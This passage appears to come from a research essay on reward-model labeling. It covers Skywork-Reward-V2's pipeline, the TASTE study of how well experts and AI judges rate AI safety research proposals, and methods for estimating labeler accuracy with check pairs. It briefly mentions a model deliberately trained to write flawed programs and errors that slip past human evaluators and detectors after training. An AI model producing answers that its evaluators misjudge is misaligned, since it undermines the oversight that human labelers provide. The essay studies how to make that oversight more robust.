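With only two options, ruling one out is the same as choosing the other, so the method doesn't make an ordinary comparison any easier. But asking narrower questions could still help with long answers. A statistician who can't follow the chemistry in two research reports may still see that one relies on an invalid test. That decides the comparison only if the other report has no equally serious flaw, so the developer would need experts to check both.

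### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a small amount of careful human work to guide a much larger amount of AI labeling. Their labelers had to use a search engine for fact-checking and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult other AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves. The team then repeated the following steps eight times:

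1. Train a reward model on pairs labeled by AI judges and test it on the pairs that people had checked.
2. For each human-checked pair, retrieve similar pairs from a large pool. The method takes eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, four if it gave the right answer a 60% chance, and one if it gave it a 90% chance.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their votes.

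This produced about a million pairs. In a second stage, the team used its reward models and AI judges to filter and relabel tens of millions more without human labeling. It trained its final models on 26 million pairs in total. The largest Qwen version, with eight billion parameters, averaged 79.3% on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. On a test where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, it picked the correct answer in only 75.1% of pairs.

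The selection rule selects pairs similar to those on which the reward model disagrees with a careful person, so it depends on the person being right. If labelers were guessing on long proofs, the reward model would disagree with them on about half of those pairs, and each apparent error would lead the rule to select eight more proofs. The search tools and code checks keep the rule from selecting pairs whose labels are noise.

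Errors that people and AI judges share would also remain. In the second stage, the method keeps a pair without relabeling it if the reward model is confident enough in the existing label, so a mistake that the reward model has learned can go unchecked.

### How well experts judge safety research

Some questions can't be settled by running code or looking up a source. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such question: which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

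Before discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when the researcher whose judgment served as the label was strongly confident after discussion, agreement was 68%. It rose to 83% when the two scores also differed by at least two points, though that figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs. For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that met both conditions. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these.

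The recorded discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A better-prepared labeler could correct those errors. In another 23%, researchers disagreed about facts that only future experiments could settle, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, so there may have been no single right answer.

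AI models did worse. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the chosen labels 60% of the time, and the other models the team tested had scores indistinguishable from chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses can easily score between 40% and 60%. Developers therefore can't yet replace experts with AI judges on this task, even though AI systems have solved many hard problems whose solutions can be checked.

Part of the problem was how the models used the information they had. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs.

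The experts' figure also has limits. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. "Accuracy" here means agreement with one confident researcher, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which research turned out better.

### Measuring ability without relying on agreement

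Agreement can't show whether labelers are right. If two people err independently and agree 68% of the time, the formula used for one person's repeated choices gives two possible accuracies for each of them, 80% or 20%. At 20%, both would usually choose the worse answer, perhaps because the same persuasive argument had misled them. Collecting more labels on the same pairs would measure the agreement rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which accuracy is correct.

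A few pairs with known answers can show whether a labeler is right 80% of the time or only 20%. If the labeler gets four out of five such pairs right, the 80% rate is 64 times as likely as the 20% rate. Showing that a group does better than guessing takes about ten labels on such pairs if its true rate is 80%, and about 380 if it is 55%. The larger number matters little, because pairs on which people are right only 55% of the time are hardly worth labeling.

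Once a developer has an estimate of labelers' accuracy on each kind of pair, the selection rule can separate two numbers that current designs usually combine. One is the reward model's probability π that answer A is better, and the other is the labeler's chance s of recognizing the better answer. The information from one label is then

information = h(π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − s)) − h(s)

If the reward model gives each of two long proofs a 50% chance of being the better one (π = 50%) and labelers are right 55% of the time, a label gives 0.007 bits of information. If the reward model is 80% sure which of two short proofs is better and labelers are right 90% of the time, a label gives 0.36 bits, about 50 times as much. A rule that selects near-ties would choose the long proofs. A developer using this formula would buy the label on the short proofs and send the long ones to an expert, give labelers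 help with them, or leave them unlabeled.

Check pairs that resemble the pairs that matter are hard to find. A developer can pair a program that passes extensive hidden tests with one that fails a few of them, or a computer-checked proof with a copy that has a planted error. For reading tasks, several people working without a time limit can establish the answer, as they did for the passages that Wen's evaluators judged. Check pairs of research proposals are harder to make, because someone would have to carry out the research.

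Planted errors may also differ from the ones that models make on their own. Wen and colleagues tested a type of detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own trained model. People who are good at finding planted errors could likewise miss the errors that models make on their own. Some check pairs should therefore come from the current policy's real mistakes, which experts would have to find through slow review.

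Labelers can also become less accurate because the answers change, even if the labelers don't. In Wen's programming task, the error rate rose from 31% to 46% because the model wrote different programs after training; the problems and time limit stayed the same. A developer who measured labelers' ability only before training would have greatly overestimated the value of their labels afterwards. The check pairs therefore need to include new answers after each round of training, just as the reward model needs new labels.
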